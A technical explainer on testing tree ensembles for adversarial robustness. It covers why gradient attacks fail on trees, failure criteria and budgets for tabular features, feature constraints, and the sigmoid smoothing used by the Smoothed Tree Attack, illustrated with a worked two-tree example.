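# Testing tree ensembles for adversarial robustness: gradient attacks on smoothed trees compared with random and black-box search

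## Tree ensembles and why their gradients are zero

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common kinds. Like neural networks, tree ensembles can give wrong answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. Testing how easily this happens requires searching for such inputs, and the best-known search methods come from research on neural networks. They follow the model's gradient, which points in the direction of input change that moves the output fastest. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it gives these methods no direction to search in. In *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022) proposed building a smooth copy of the ensemble and running the gradient search on the copy.

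### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature with a fixed number (is income above 40,000?), and the result determines whether the input goes to the left or right child. The input ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The route from root to leaf is called a path.

Training grows the tree greedily from the root down. At each node, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, explain, the algorithm evaluates the possible features and thresholds and keeps the best-scoring pair:

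$$j^*, v^* = \arg\max_{j,\,v} S(j, v, \mathcal{I})$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of training examples that reached the node, $j$ is a feature, $v$ is a threshold, and $S$ measures how well the split separates the labels, for instance by information gain.

A random forest trains many such trees independently, each on a random resample of the data and with a random subset of features on offer at each split, and then averages them. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors the earlier ones left behind. For the widely used XGBoost library, *PDx* (2025), a paper on credit-risk forecasting, gives the update as

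$$\hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}^{(k-1)} + \eta\, f_k(\mathbf{x})$$

where $f_k$ is the $k$-th tree and the learning rate $\eta$ scales its contribution.

The gradient in "gradient boosting" is the slope of the training loss with respect to the model's *score*. This slope exists because the loss is a smooth function of the score. An attacker needs a different gradient, the slope with respect to the *input*.

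Once training ends, the two kinds of ensemble have the same form. The score is a weighted sum over trees,

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{|T|} w_t\, \mathcal{D}_t(\mathbf{x})$$

and in a two-class problem the label is the sign of the score.

Tree ensembles remain in daily use. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, reported in November 2025 that banks mainly use models based on decision trees for credit scoring and fraud detection, though the workshops behind that finding covered only 13 banks (annex, ECB Banking Supervision, 2025). Part of the appeal is speed. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 1.2 and 1.4 milliseconds for two boosted-tree libraries on a single CPU core, against 151 to 1,275 milliseconds on a GPU for large pretrained networks that were more accurate on average. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues,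 2026) compared the accuracy of boosted trees, neural networks and pretrained models across 3,030 tabular datasets and found no dominant winner.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input changed within a stated bound so that the model's prediction changes when it should not. The bound is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. If a transaction sits on the "fraud" side of a model's boundary and a two-cent change in the amount moves it to the "legitimate" side, the altered transaction is an adversarial example. The smallest change that alters the prediction for a given input $\mathbf{x}_0$ is its minimal adversarial perturbation, which Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write as

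$$r_p^* = \min_{\boldsymbol\delta} \|\boldsymbol\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sign}\, f(\mathbf{x}_0 + \boldsymbol\delta) \neq \mathrm{sign}\, f(\mathbf{x}_0)$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the measure of size. With $p = \infty$, the size of a change is the largest change to any single feature.

A white-box attack uses the model's internal structure, which for a tree ensemble means its splits and leaf values. A black-box attack only submits inputs and reads outputs, which may be scores (a score-based attack) or labels alone (a decision-based attack). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also divides attacks of this type into white-box and black-box.

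A tester usually owns the model and wants to know how it behaves in the worst case. White-box attacks are often called unrealistic because an outsider rarely has the model file, but that objection carries less weight in testing. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) placed no limit on the attacker's information because they wanted to measure the robustness of the model itself, regardless of what a particular attacker knew.

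The standard white-box attacks on neural networks all work by raising a loss $\mathcal{J}(f, \mathbf{x}, y)$, a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label $y$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) does it in a single step:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J}(f, \mathbf{x}, y)\big)$$

Every feature moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever the sign of its derivative indicates will raise the loss. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each one:

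$$\mathbf{x}^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\mathbf{x}^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J}(f, \mathbf{x}^{(i)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

If a feature has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget so that repeated runs follow different paths.

Castiglione and colleagues point out that both methods assume that the attacker can see inside the model and that the model is differentiable. The owner of a tree ensemble can see inside it, but the ensemble is not differentiable.

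### A two-tree example

Two small trees are enough to show the failure, and the same pair will serve throughout. The inputs have two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

- Tree A gives +1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above 0, −0.5 if only $x_1$ is above 0, and −1 if $x_1$ is not above 0.
- Tree B gives +0.6 if $x_2$ is above 1, and −0.2 otherwise.

Each leaf owns a rectangular region of the input space, the set of points whose tests lead there. Zhang and colleagues call this region the leaf's bounding box. An input lands in one leaf of every tree at once, so it lies where those boxes overlap, and throughout the overlap the ensemble's score is a constant. Tree A has three leaves and Tree B has two, which makes six combinations. One of them is impossible, because no point has $x_2$ both at most 0 and above 1. The other five cover the plane:

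| Region | Tree A | Tree B | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 1$ | +1 | +0.6 | +1.6 | positive |
| $x_1 > 0$, $0 < x_2 \le 1$ | +1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | positive |
| $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | negative |
| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 > 1$ | −1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | negative |
| $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 1$ | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | negative |

The input $\mathbf{x} = (0.3, 0.4)$, whose positive label we assume is correct, falls in the second row, with a score of 0.8. Changing $x_1$ to 0.31 or $x_2$ to 0.39 leaves the score at 0.8, so both partial derivatives are zero. On an edge such as $x_1 = 0$, the score jumps from −1.2 to 0.8 and has no derivative.

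A smooth loss does not rescue the attack. With the logistic loss $\mathcal{J} = \log(1 + e^{-y f(\mathbf{x})})$ and $y = +1$, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is about −0.31, so a lower score would indeed raise the loss. But the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{J} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{J}}{\partial f}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f = -0.31 \times (0, 0) = (0, 0)$$

FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the input it started from. PGD does the same however many steps it runs. (A finite-difference estimate, which compares the scores at two nearby points, is zero as well unless a threshold happens to lie between them.)

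Yet the input is easy to attack. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.3, to exactly 0, switches Tree A from +1 to −1, which drops the score to −1.2 and flips the label. Lowering $x_2$ also flips the label, with a score of −0.7, but it takes a larger change of 0.4. Raising $x_2$ past 1 only makes the score more positive. The minimal adversarial perturbation is therefore 0.3.

A random start helps PGD a little because the starting point may already be across the decision boundary. With a budget of $\epsilon = 0.35$, a uniformly random starting point has $x_1$ between −0.05 and 0.65, so it lies on the negative side in 0.05/0.70 of cases, or about 7%. In the other 93%, PGD starts inside the positive box, where the gradient is zero, and never moves. The attack therefore does no better than a single random guess, and the computation spent on gradient steps is wasted.

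### Zero gradient and robustness

A small gradient is at least weak evidence that nearby inputs get similar scores in a neural network, but not in a tree ensemble. The ensemble's gradient is zero whether the input is 0.3 or 0.0001 from the edge of the region where its score is constant.

A tree ensemble may not be robust even if every FGSM attack on it fails. Chen and colleagues note that people might think trees are more robust than neural networks because trees are non-smooth, but their experiments contradict this. They used a decision-based method, which needs no gradient, to attack boosted ensembles of 200 trees, each of depth 8, on images of digits and of clothing. The changes that fooled the ordinarily trained models looked like imperceptible noise. Chen and colleagues also point to several proposed defences for neural networks that worked by obscuring the gradient, and to a later attack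 that got past them.

Kantchelian and colleagues compared model types by training seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They picked 100 test images that all seven classified correctly and measured how far each image had to change before each model got it wrong. The boosted ensemble had a test error of 0.25%, the same as the neural network's, and the random forest did slightly better at 0.20%. But the two tree ensembles were the least robust of the seven under all four measures of distance.

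The comparison is somewhat biased against the tree ensembles. An exact solver found the true minimum change for them, but for the neural network and one other model the researchers had to use approximate searches, which can miss smaller changes and so make a model look more robust than it is. This probably doesn't explain the ranking, since the other three models were also measured exactly and still ranked above the trees. But the comparison covers only one easy image task, so it is weak evidence of how these types of model would rank on credit or fraud data.

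Ordinary training gives some reason to expect fragility, because the split score $S$ depends on which side of the threshold each training example falls and usually not on how far away it is. Chen and colleagues give an example of ten points, all close to the threshold, that a single split classifies with an accuracy of 0.8. If an adversary can move each point within a small square, the accuracy can fall to 0.

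### Why testers settle for approximate searches

In the two-tree example, we can find the answer from the table by measuring the distance to each box with the other label and taking the nearest. But the table grows exponentially with the number of trees, since an ensemble of $K$ trees with $N$ leaves each has up to $N^K$ combinations of leaves. For 200 trees of depth 8, with at most 256 leaves per tree, the upper bound is $256^{200}$, or more than $10^{481}$. Many of those combinations are impossible, like the sixth one above, but too many remain to enumerate.

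Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method can efficiently avoid this enumeration in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, into a tree ensemble. For example, given a formula with 13 clauses, each of the form "a or not-b or c", the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all 13.

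1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a small tree that tests the clause's three variables in turn.
3. In each tree, exactly one path corresponds to the clause being false. The leaf at its end holds −13, and every other leaf holds +1.

If an assignment satisfies every clause, the score is 13. If any clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Checking a proposed input is also quick, since it takes one pass through the trees, so deciding whether any input gets the other label is NP-complete.

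Finding the minimal adversarial perturbation is at least as hard as answering that question, because it also requires finding the nearest such input. Later work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, usually shortens this to the claim that finding the minimal perturbation is NP-complete for general ensembles.

The result concerns the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles ordinary training produces may be easy to attack in practice, and Zhang and colleagues list special forms with fast exact algorithms, including single decision trees and boosted ensembles whose trees have only one split each. Exact solvers for the general problem can be very slow on large ensembles, and a tester may have thousands of inputs, so most testing relies on approximate searches. Any adversarial example such a search finds is real, and the size of its perturbation is an upper bound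 on the minimum. If the search finds none, the input may be robust, or the search may have failed as PGD does at (0.3, 0.4).

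## Deciding what the test must show

In the two-tree example, a failure was a nearby input with the other label. A real test needs a more exact definition, so the tester has to decide how far an input may move, how much the prediction may shift, and which changed inputs could exist.

### The failure criterion

Castiglione and colleagues define a failure with four choices: a distance $\Phi$ between inputs, a distance $\Psi$ between predictions, a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ and a tolerance $\delta$ for the shift in the prediction. A changed input $\mathbf{x}'$ is a failure of the model $\mathcal{M}$ if

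$$\Psi\big(\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{x}'), \mathcal{M}(\mathbf{x})\big) > \delta \quad \text{while} \quad \Phi(\mathbf{x}', \mathbf{x}) < \epsilon$$

Usually $\Phi$ is the largest change to any single feature, and $\Psi$ is the absolute difference between the two predictions.

The tolerance matters when people use the score itself. In the two-tree example, the input (0.3, 1.1) has a score of 1.6. Lowering $x_2$ by 0.1, to exactly 1, drops the score to 0.8, but the label stays positive. With $\delta = 0.5$, this is a failure for a lender that sets interest rates from the score, but not for one that only approves or refuses loans. The second lender can use $\delta = 0$ and let $\Psi$ be 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match.

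The strict inequality on $\epsilon$ matters because, with trees, the minimal adversarial perturbation often equals the budget. At (0.3, 0.4), for example, the minimal perturbation is exactly 0.3, so with a budget of 0.3 the input passes if perturbations must be less than the budget and fails if they can be at most the budget. The same happens whenever a feature holds whole numbers and the budget is 1.

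The formula also compares the model's prediction on the changed input with its prediction on the original, and does not use the true label. A small change that corrects a wrong prediction therefore counts as a failure. Castiglione and colleagues state this criterion but report accuracy under attack, which depends on the true label.

### Two ways to measure robustness

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, at one fixed budget. The minimal adversarial perturbation is a distance, and each input has its own. The distances contain more information. If $r_i$ is the minimal perturbation for input $i$, and a change of exactly $\epsilon$ is allowed, then

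$$\mathrm{Acc}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{x}_i \text{ correct at the start and } r_i > \epsilon\big]$$

A tester who knows every distance can calculate the accuracy at any budget, but accuracy at one budget isn't enough to determine the distances. Testing at a fixed budget takes less computation because the search can stop at the first success.

Averaging the distances discards much of the extra information. Suppose model A has minimal perturbations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 on four inputs, and model B has 0.4 on all four. Model A has the higher average (0.5 against 0.4), but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change its predictions on three of the four inputs and none of model B's.

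A compromise is to repeat the fixed-budget test at several budgets. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tests random forests and XGBoost models at ten budgets and averages the resulting curve into a single score, the Robustness Index. The curve can also show that a search is weak. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true accuracy can't rise with the budget, but measured accuracy sometimes does. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a credit-scoring neural network's accuracy under attack at budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5 as 23.8%, 7.9%, 2.2% and 7.1%. The last figure must be too high, because the search at the largest budget missed adversarial examples that the search at a smaller one had found.

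Accuracy under attack also mixes two kinds of error, the mistakes that the model made anyway and the ones that the attack caused. To separate them, divide the drop by the starting accuracy:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{attack}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

If an attack lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%, it succeeded on 20 of every 80 correctly classified inputs, a success rate of 25%. A drop from 40% to 20% would be a success rate of 50%. This calculation assumes that the tester perturbs only correctly classified inputs, because perturbing the others might correct some of them and offset part of the drop in accuracy.

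Simonetto and colleagues attack only correctly classified inputs from the class that someone would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses or rejected loans. This makes sense for security testing, since few people want their legitimate website blocked. But their accuracies therefore describe only one class and aren't comparable with accuracies over a whole test set.

### Budgets for features with different units

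Image attacks can use one budget for every feature because every feature is a pixel. A credit model might instead use age in years, income in dollars and the used share of a credit limit, which runs from 0 to 1. An absolute budget of 0.2 would let age change by about ten weeks and income by 20 cents, but the credit share by a fifth of its range. The test would then mostly measure how the model responds to changes in the credit share. Developers normally rescale inputs for a neural network, but tree ensembles don't need this because each split only compares a value with a threshold. Castiglione and colleagues point out that training data for tree ensembles often stays in its raw units.

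One remedy is to measure changes in standard deviations, as Rajhans and Khawarev do, with a maximum of 0.3. This works less well for skewed features. If a few very rich applicants raise the standard deviation of income to \$50,000, a change of 0.3 standard deviations is \$15,000, which is small for some applicants and most of a year's pay for others.

The Smoothed Tree Attack (STA), the method that Castiglione and colleagues propose, uses percentiles. Let $F_j(x_j)$ be the share of training examples whose value of feature $j$ is at most $x_j$. The attack may then choose any value in

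$$x'_j \in \Big[F_j^{-1}\big(F_j(x_j) - \epsilon\big),\; F_j^{-1}\big(F_j(x_j) + \epsilon\big)\Big]$$

To estimate $F_j$, Castiglione and colleagues sort the training values, assign each its percentile, and interpolate linearly between them. The calculation also has to cut off percentiles below 0 or above 1. In effect, $\Phi$ becomes the largest change in any feature's percentile, so a budget of 0.2 lets each feature move by up to 20 percentile points, whatever its units.

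| Budget | A median value may move between | A 10th-percentile value may move between | Average share of the data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30th and 70th percentiles | lowest value and 30th percentile | 36% |
| 0.5 | lowest and highest values | lowest value and 60th percentile | 75% |
| 0.8 | lowest and highest values | lowest value and 90th percentile | 96% |

The last column is $2\epsilon - \epsilon^2$, which holds for a feature without repeated values.

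Percentiles also cause problems at the extremes and when values repeat. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an applicant at the 80th percentile of income may move up to the highest income in the data. Now suppose 90% of applicants report no capital gains. If the code gives zero a percentile of 0.9, all of them may move to the largest gain in the data. If it gives zero the middle of its range, 0.45, the upper limit is the 65th percentile, which is still zero, so the feature can't move at all. Castiglione and colleagues don't explain how they handle ties, so someone repeating their test could get different numbers.

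Their formula (equation 12 of the preprint) is also ambiguous. The lower limit is marked with the current search step but the upper limit isn't, so a reader can't tell whether the interval stays around the original input or follows the search. It has to stay around the original. Otherwise, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a value at the 10th percentile could reach the 30th on the first step and the 90th on the fourth. The budget would limit each step but not the total change, so a longer search could move the input further. The failure criterion measures distance from $\mathbf{x}$, and Simonetto and colleagues also define their allowed region explicitly around the original input. The simplest safeguard is to compute every interval once, before the search starts.

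### What a failure at each budget means

The criterion counts any changed prediction within the budget as a fault, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would pass. But some predictions should change. The budget applies to each feature separately, so with $\epsilon = 0.8$ an attack can give the median applicant the highest income in the data, the lowest debt and the longest employment record at the same time. A sensible lender would change its decision about that applicant.

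So a low score at 0.8, such as the zero accuracy of both breast-cancer models under STA, shows little more than that the model uses its features. A budget of 0.5 has nearly the same problem. A failure at 0.2 is more informative, particularly if only one or two features moved, but moving every feature from the median to the 30th percentile still gives the record of a noticeably different person.

The largest budget that Rajhans and Khawarev used, 0.3 standard deviations, moves a bell-shaped feature from the median to about the 62nd percentile. That is about 0.12 on STA's scale, well below the smallest budget for which Castiglione and colleagues report results. A tester worried about small, unnoticed changes would probably want budgets of 0.01 to 0.05. It would be even better to base the budget on something relevant to the application, such as the typical gap between the income people declare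 and the income on their payslips.

### Inputs that could exist

Even a small change can produce an impossible input. Simonetto and colleagues add this to the definition of an allowed change:

$$\Delta_p(\mathbf{x}) = \big\{\boldsymbol\delta : \|\boldsymbol\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol\delta \models \Omega \big\}$$

The bold $\boldsymbol\delta$ is the change to the input, not the tolerance, and $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol\delta \models \Omega$ means the changed input satisfies every rule in the list $\Omega$. The rules can hold a feature fixed, limit its range, restrict its type or relate it to other features.

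Which features a test should fix depends on the threat. An applicant can't alter her date of birth, but a clerk can mistype it, so a test for data-entry errors should let that feature change. In their credit data, Simonetto and colleagues fix the 19 features that the lender controls. In a dataset of network traffic, used to detect machines under an attacker's control, 432 of 756 features can change.

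Some features can move in only one direction. In the traffic data, for example, an attacker can't reduce the number of connections. In *Treant*, which presents a method for training robust trees, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues argue that distance limits handle such cases badly, and replace them with a list of permitted edits. Each edit has a condition, a range and a cost, and the attacker has a fixed total budget. In their example, an edit with a cost of 1 adds anything from 0 to 3 to a feature whose value is between 6 and 10. The feature starts at 9, the tree's threshold is 12, and the attacker's budget is 2. Adding 3 first gives 12, which doesn't cross the threshold and is too high for a second edit. Adding 1 and then 3 gives 13, which crosses the threshold. Whether an attack is possible here therefore depends on the order of the edits as well as the size of the change.

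A tester has to round whole-number features to a value inside the percentile interval, then run the rounded input through the original model again. Suppose an applicant has 2 dependants, the interval runs from 1.6 to 2.8, and a tree splits at 2.5. A search that accepts fractions can return 2.6 and report a failure, but no applicant can have 2.6 dependants. The only whole number in the interval is 2, so the feature can't change.

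Categories are worse because their codes usually have no order. If the codes for a loan's purpose are 1 for a car, 2 for education and 3 for furniture, education isn't meaningfully between the other two, and 2.4 means nothing. Many developers instead give each category its own yes-or-no column. A search may then set two columns to "yes", or set one to 0.51, which a tree that splits at 0.5 treats as "yes". A valid change must switch one column off and another on at the same time.

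*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack designed for images, pushed a categorical feature describing the state of a network connection to values as high as 247,739. A constrained version kept the values valid and took little extra time. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) also says that HopSkipJump needs careful adaptation for categorical or mixed data.

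German Credit and Adult, two of the three datasets in STA's main comparison, have many categorical features, but Castiglione and colleagues don't say how they encoded or perturbed them. They also don't describe any check that a changed input is possible. Some of the failures they count may therefore come from inputs that describe people who couldn't exist, and there is no way to tell how many.

The last difficulty is that some features depend on each other. If an applicant has monthly debts of \$1,000 and an income of \$4,000, the ratio of debt to income is 0.25. A search that raises the income to \$5,000 must also lower the ratio to 0.20, and the second change may undo the effect of the first. Simonetto and colleagues list 14 such rules for a dataset of web addresses, including that the host name can't be longer than the whole address. An outside attacker may not know how a bank computes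 its features, but the bank's own testers do, so they can change the raw application form and recompute everything else.

Researchers often leave these relationships out. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which features could change, and only 13 also considered both structural rules and relationships between features.

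### How constraints change the measured result

In practice, accuracy under attack often falls when the attack takes constraints into account. With a perfect search it would rise or stay the same, because constraints remove options from the attacker.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared the two kinds of attack on neural networks for tabular data. They counted an impossible input as a failed attack, on the grounds that a monitoring system could detect and reject it. The table gives a selection of their accuracies, in percent, for the class under attack:

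| Task and network | No attack | Attack ignoring constraints | Attack using constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| Phishing addresses, STG | 93.3 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer trained on adversarial examples | 93.9 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| Credit scoring, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |

The credit-scoring network has no robustness against the better attack, but it looks perfectly robust in the third column because that search ignored the constraints and tried impossible inputs. The choice of attack can also change the ranking of models. On phishing addresses, the ordinarily trained TabTransformer looks safer than STG when the attack ignores the constraints, but is far weaker when the attack respects them. In other rows the two attacks' results differ by only a point or two, so a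 tester can't apply a standard correction.

The opposite mistake is to count impossible inputs as successes, which makes the model look weaker than it is. STA's published accuracies could contain this error because they come without a validity check.

Discarding bad inputs at the end is therefore not enough, and the search has to aim for valid ones. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* describes two ways of doing this. The first subtracts a penalty from the loss that the attack is trying to raise:

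$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathcal{J}(f, \mathbf{x}, y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(\mathbf{x}, \omega)$$

Each penalty is zero when the input satisfies the rule $\omega$ and grows as the input gets further from satisfying it. The second is a repair after each step, which recomputes any feature that a formula determines, such as the debt ratio above.

An earlier attack that relied only on penalties did little on phishing addresses, leaving TabTransformer with an accuracy of 91.9%. The new gradient attack, which added repairs, adaptive steps and a second, random starting point, cut this to 10.9%. How much the repairs helped depended on the data. Removing them raised accuracy under attack from 6.3% to 30.4% on one credit-scoring network, but barely changed it on phishing addresses.

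Gradient attacks can also miss weaknesses that other searches find. On the botnet data, the new gradient attack left all five networks at their original accuracy, but MOEVA, a genetic search, cut one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. MOEVA combines altered inputs to make new ones and keeps those that come closest to causing a wrong answer with a small change and few broken rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses both attacks on large pretrained models.

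All these accuracies were measured on neural networks, so we can't tell from them how large the gap would be for a tree ensemble. But the gap arises because the search can produce impossible inputs, and that applies to trees as well. MOEVA needs no gradient, so it can attack a tree ensemble directly. A gradient attack on a smoothed model could use the same penalties and repairs, though Castiglione and colleagues didn't try this.

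## Replacing hard splits with sigmoids and choosing the temperature

A tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so STA runs its gradient search on a copy in which the result of each split changes gradually with the input's distance from the threshold. The gradient then depends on how close the input is to crossing the threshold.

### Building the smoothed model

Suppose a node tests whether feature $x_j$ is above a threshold $v$. In the original model, the input goes to one of the node's two children. In the smoothed model, it goes to both, with weights that add up to 1. The weight on the "above" child is

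$$q(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{x_j - v}{\tau \sigma_j}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation in the training data, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Their product, $\tau\sigma_j$, is the width of the transition. An input's weight is 0.5 at the threshold, 0.73 one width above it, and 0.95 three widths above it.

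Dividing by $\sigma_j$ lets one temperature work for features with different units. If income has a standard deviation of \$50,000 and the used share of a credit limit has one of 0.25, a temperature of 0.1 gives widths of \$5,000 and 0.025. But skew inflates a feature's standard deviation, which blurs its splits too much for most applicants. Skew also causes trouble in budgets measured in standard deviations. STA avoids this by measuring its budget in percentiles, but its split widths still have the problem.

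The node's output is the weighted average of its children's outputs:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k(\mathbf{x}) = q_k(\mathbf{x})\, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k^{\text{above}}(\mathbf{x}) + \big(1 - q_k(\mathbf{x})\big)\, \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k^{\text{below}}(\mathbf{x})$$

In equation 4 of their preprint, Castiglione and colleagues multiply both weights by the left child's output and leave out the right child's. Since the weights add up to 1, each node would copy its left child, so the whole tree would return its leftmost leaf for every input and its gradient would be zero everywhere. Their later formula for the full ensemble is correct, so this is probably a typing error, but anyone who codes the attack from equation 4 will get a model that can't be attacked.

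Working down from the root, the weight of each path is the product of the weights at its splits. A tree's output is the sum of its leaf values, each multiplied by the weight of its path, and the ensemble adds up the trees as before:

$$\tilde{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{t=1}^{|T|} w_t \sum_{p \in P_t} v_p \prod_{l=1}^{|L_p|} q^p_{t,l}(\mathbf{x})$$

$P_t$ is the set of paths in tree $t$, $v_p$ is the value of the leaf at the end of path $p$, and $q^p_{t,l}$ is the weight on the child that the path takes at its $l$-th split. With more than two classes, the code must compute one such sum per class. The preprint's formula picks the class with the highest score, but no term in its sum depends on the class, so the reader has to add that dependence.

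Differentiating a smoothed tree shows what the attack can now detect:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde{\mathcal{D}}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{k \text{ splits on } j} R_k \cdot \big(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k^{\text{above}} - \tilde{\mathcal{D}}_k^{\text{below}}\big) \cdot \frac{q_k (1 - q_k)}{\tau \sigma_j}$$

$R_k$ is the weight with which the input reaches node $k$. A split therefore has a large effect on the gradient if the input reaches it with high weight, its two branches have very different outputs, and the input is close to its threshold.

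### The two-tree example at different temperatures

Take $\sigma = 1$ for both features and $\tau = 0.1$. At (0.3, 0.4), the weight on $x_1 > 0$ is sigmoid(3) = 0.953, the weight on $x_2 > 0$ is sigmoid(4) = 0.982, and the weight on $x_2 > 1$ is sigmoid(−6) = 0.002. The five leaves contribute:

| Leaf | Path weight | Leaf value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A, both features above 0 | 0.935 | +1 | +0.935 |
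| Tree A, only $x_1$ above 0 | 0.017 | −0.5 | −0.009 |
| Tree A, $x_1$ not above 0 | 0.047 | −1 | −0.047 |
| Tree B, $x_2$ above 1 | 0.002 | +0.6 | +0.001 |
| Tree B, $x_2$ not above 1 | 0.998 | −0.2 | −0.200 |

The smoothed score is 0.68, against 0.8 in the original model. For $x_1$, the only split is Tree A's root. Its "above" side has an output of 0.973 and its other side −1, so the derivative is

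$$1 \times 1.973 \times \frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{0.1} \approx 0.89$$

The derivative for $x_2$ is about 0.27, of which 0.25 comes from Tree A and 0.02 from Tree B. Both derivatives are positive, so the attack should lower both features, and $x_1$ matters more. This is correct, since the label flips when $x_1$ drops by 0.3 or $x_2$ drops by 0.4.

FGSM now works with a budget of 0.35, moving the input to (−0.05, 0.05), where the original model's score is −1.2. When run on the original model, the same attack did not move the input.

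The result depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Smoothed score | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the smoothed copy is almost identical to the original and almost as hard to attack. The thresholds are 30 and 40 widths from the input, where the sigmoid is flat. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of $10^{-16}$ is large enough in principle, provided it doesn't round to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, sigmoid(30) rounds to exactly 1, so the standard formula for its slope, $q(1-q)$, gives exactly 0. This happens to any input more than about 17 widths above a threshold. STA's published update adds the gradient itself, not its sign,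 so a tiny gradient produces a tiny step even when it doesn't round to zero.

At a temperature of 1, the smoothed score is −0.11, so the smoothed model gives the input a different label from the original model before the attack starts. A search that stops when the smoothed label flips would stop immediately and return the input unchanged. The gradient is also worse, with the larger derivative now on $x_2$. Nearly half of that derivative comes from Tree B's threshold at 1, which is irrelevant because lowering $x_2$ from 0.4 doesn't change Tree B's output. Both signs happen to be right, so FGSM still succeeds, but in a large ensemble many irrelevant thresholds could outweigh the few that matter and reverse the sign.

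Raising the temperature further doesn't increase the gradient, because every split weight approaches 0.5 and the score approaches the same value (−0.175 in this example) for every input.

Even at a good temperature, the smoothed and original models disagree near the boundary. At $\tau = 0.1$, with $x_2$ held at 0.4, the smoothed label flips when $x_1$ falls to 0.044, but the original label doesn't flip until $x_1$ reaches 0. Every input between those values is an adversarial example for the smoothed model only. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the smoothed model tends to the original everywhere except exactly on a threshold, where the weight stays at 0.5. At (0, 0.4), the smoothed score tends to −0.2, halfway between the original model's scores on the two sides, whereas the original score there is −1.2. This exception matters because minimal adversarial perturbations usually end on or just past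 a threshold.

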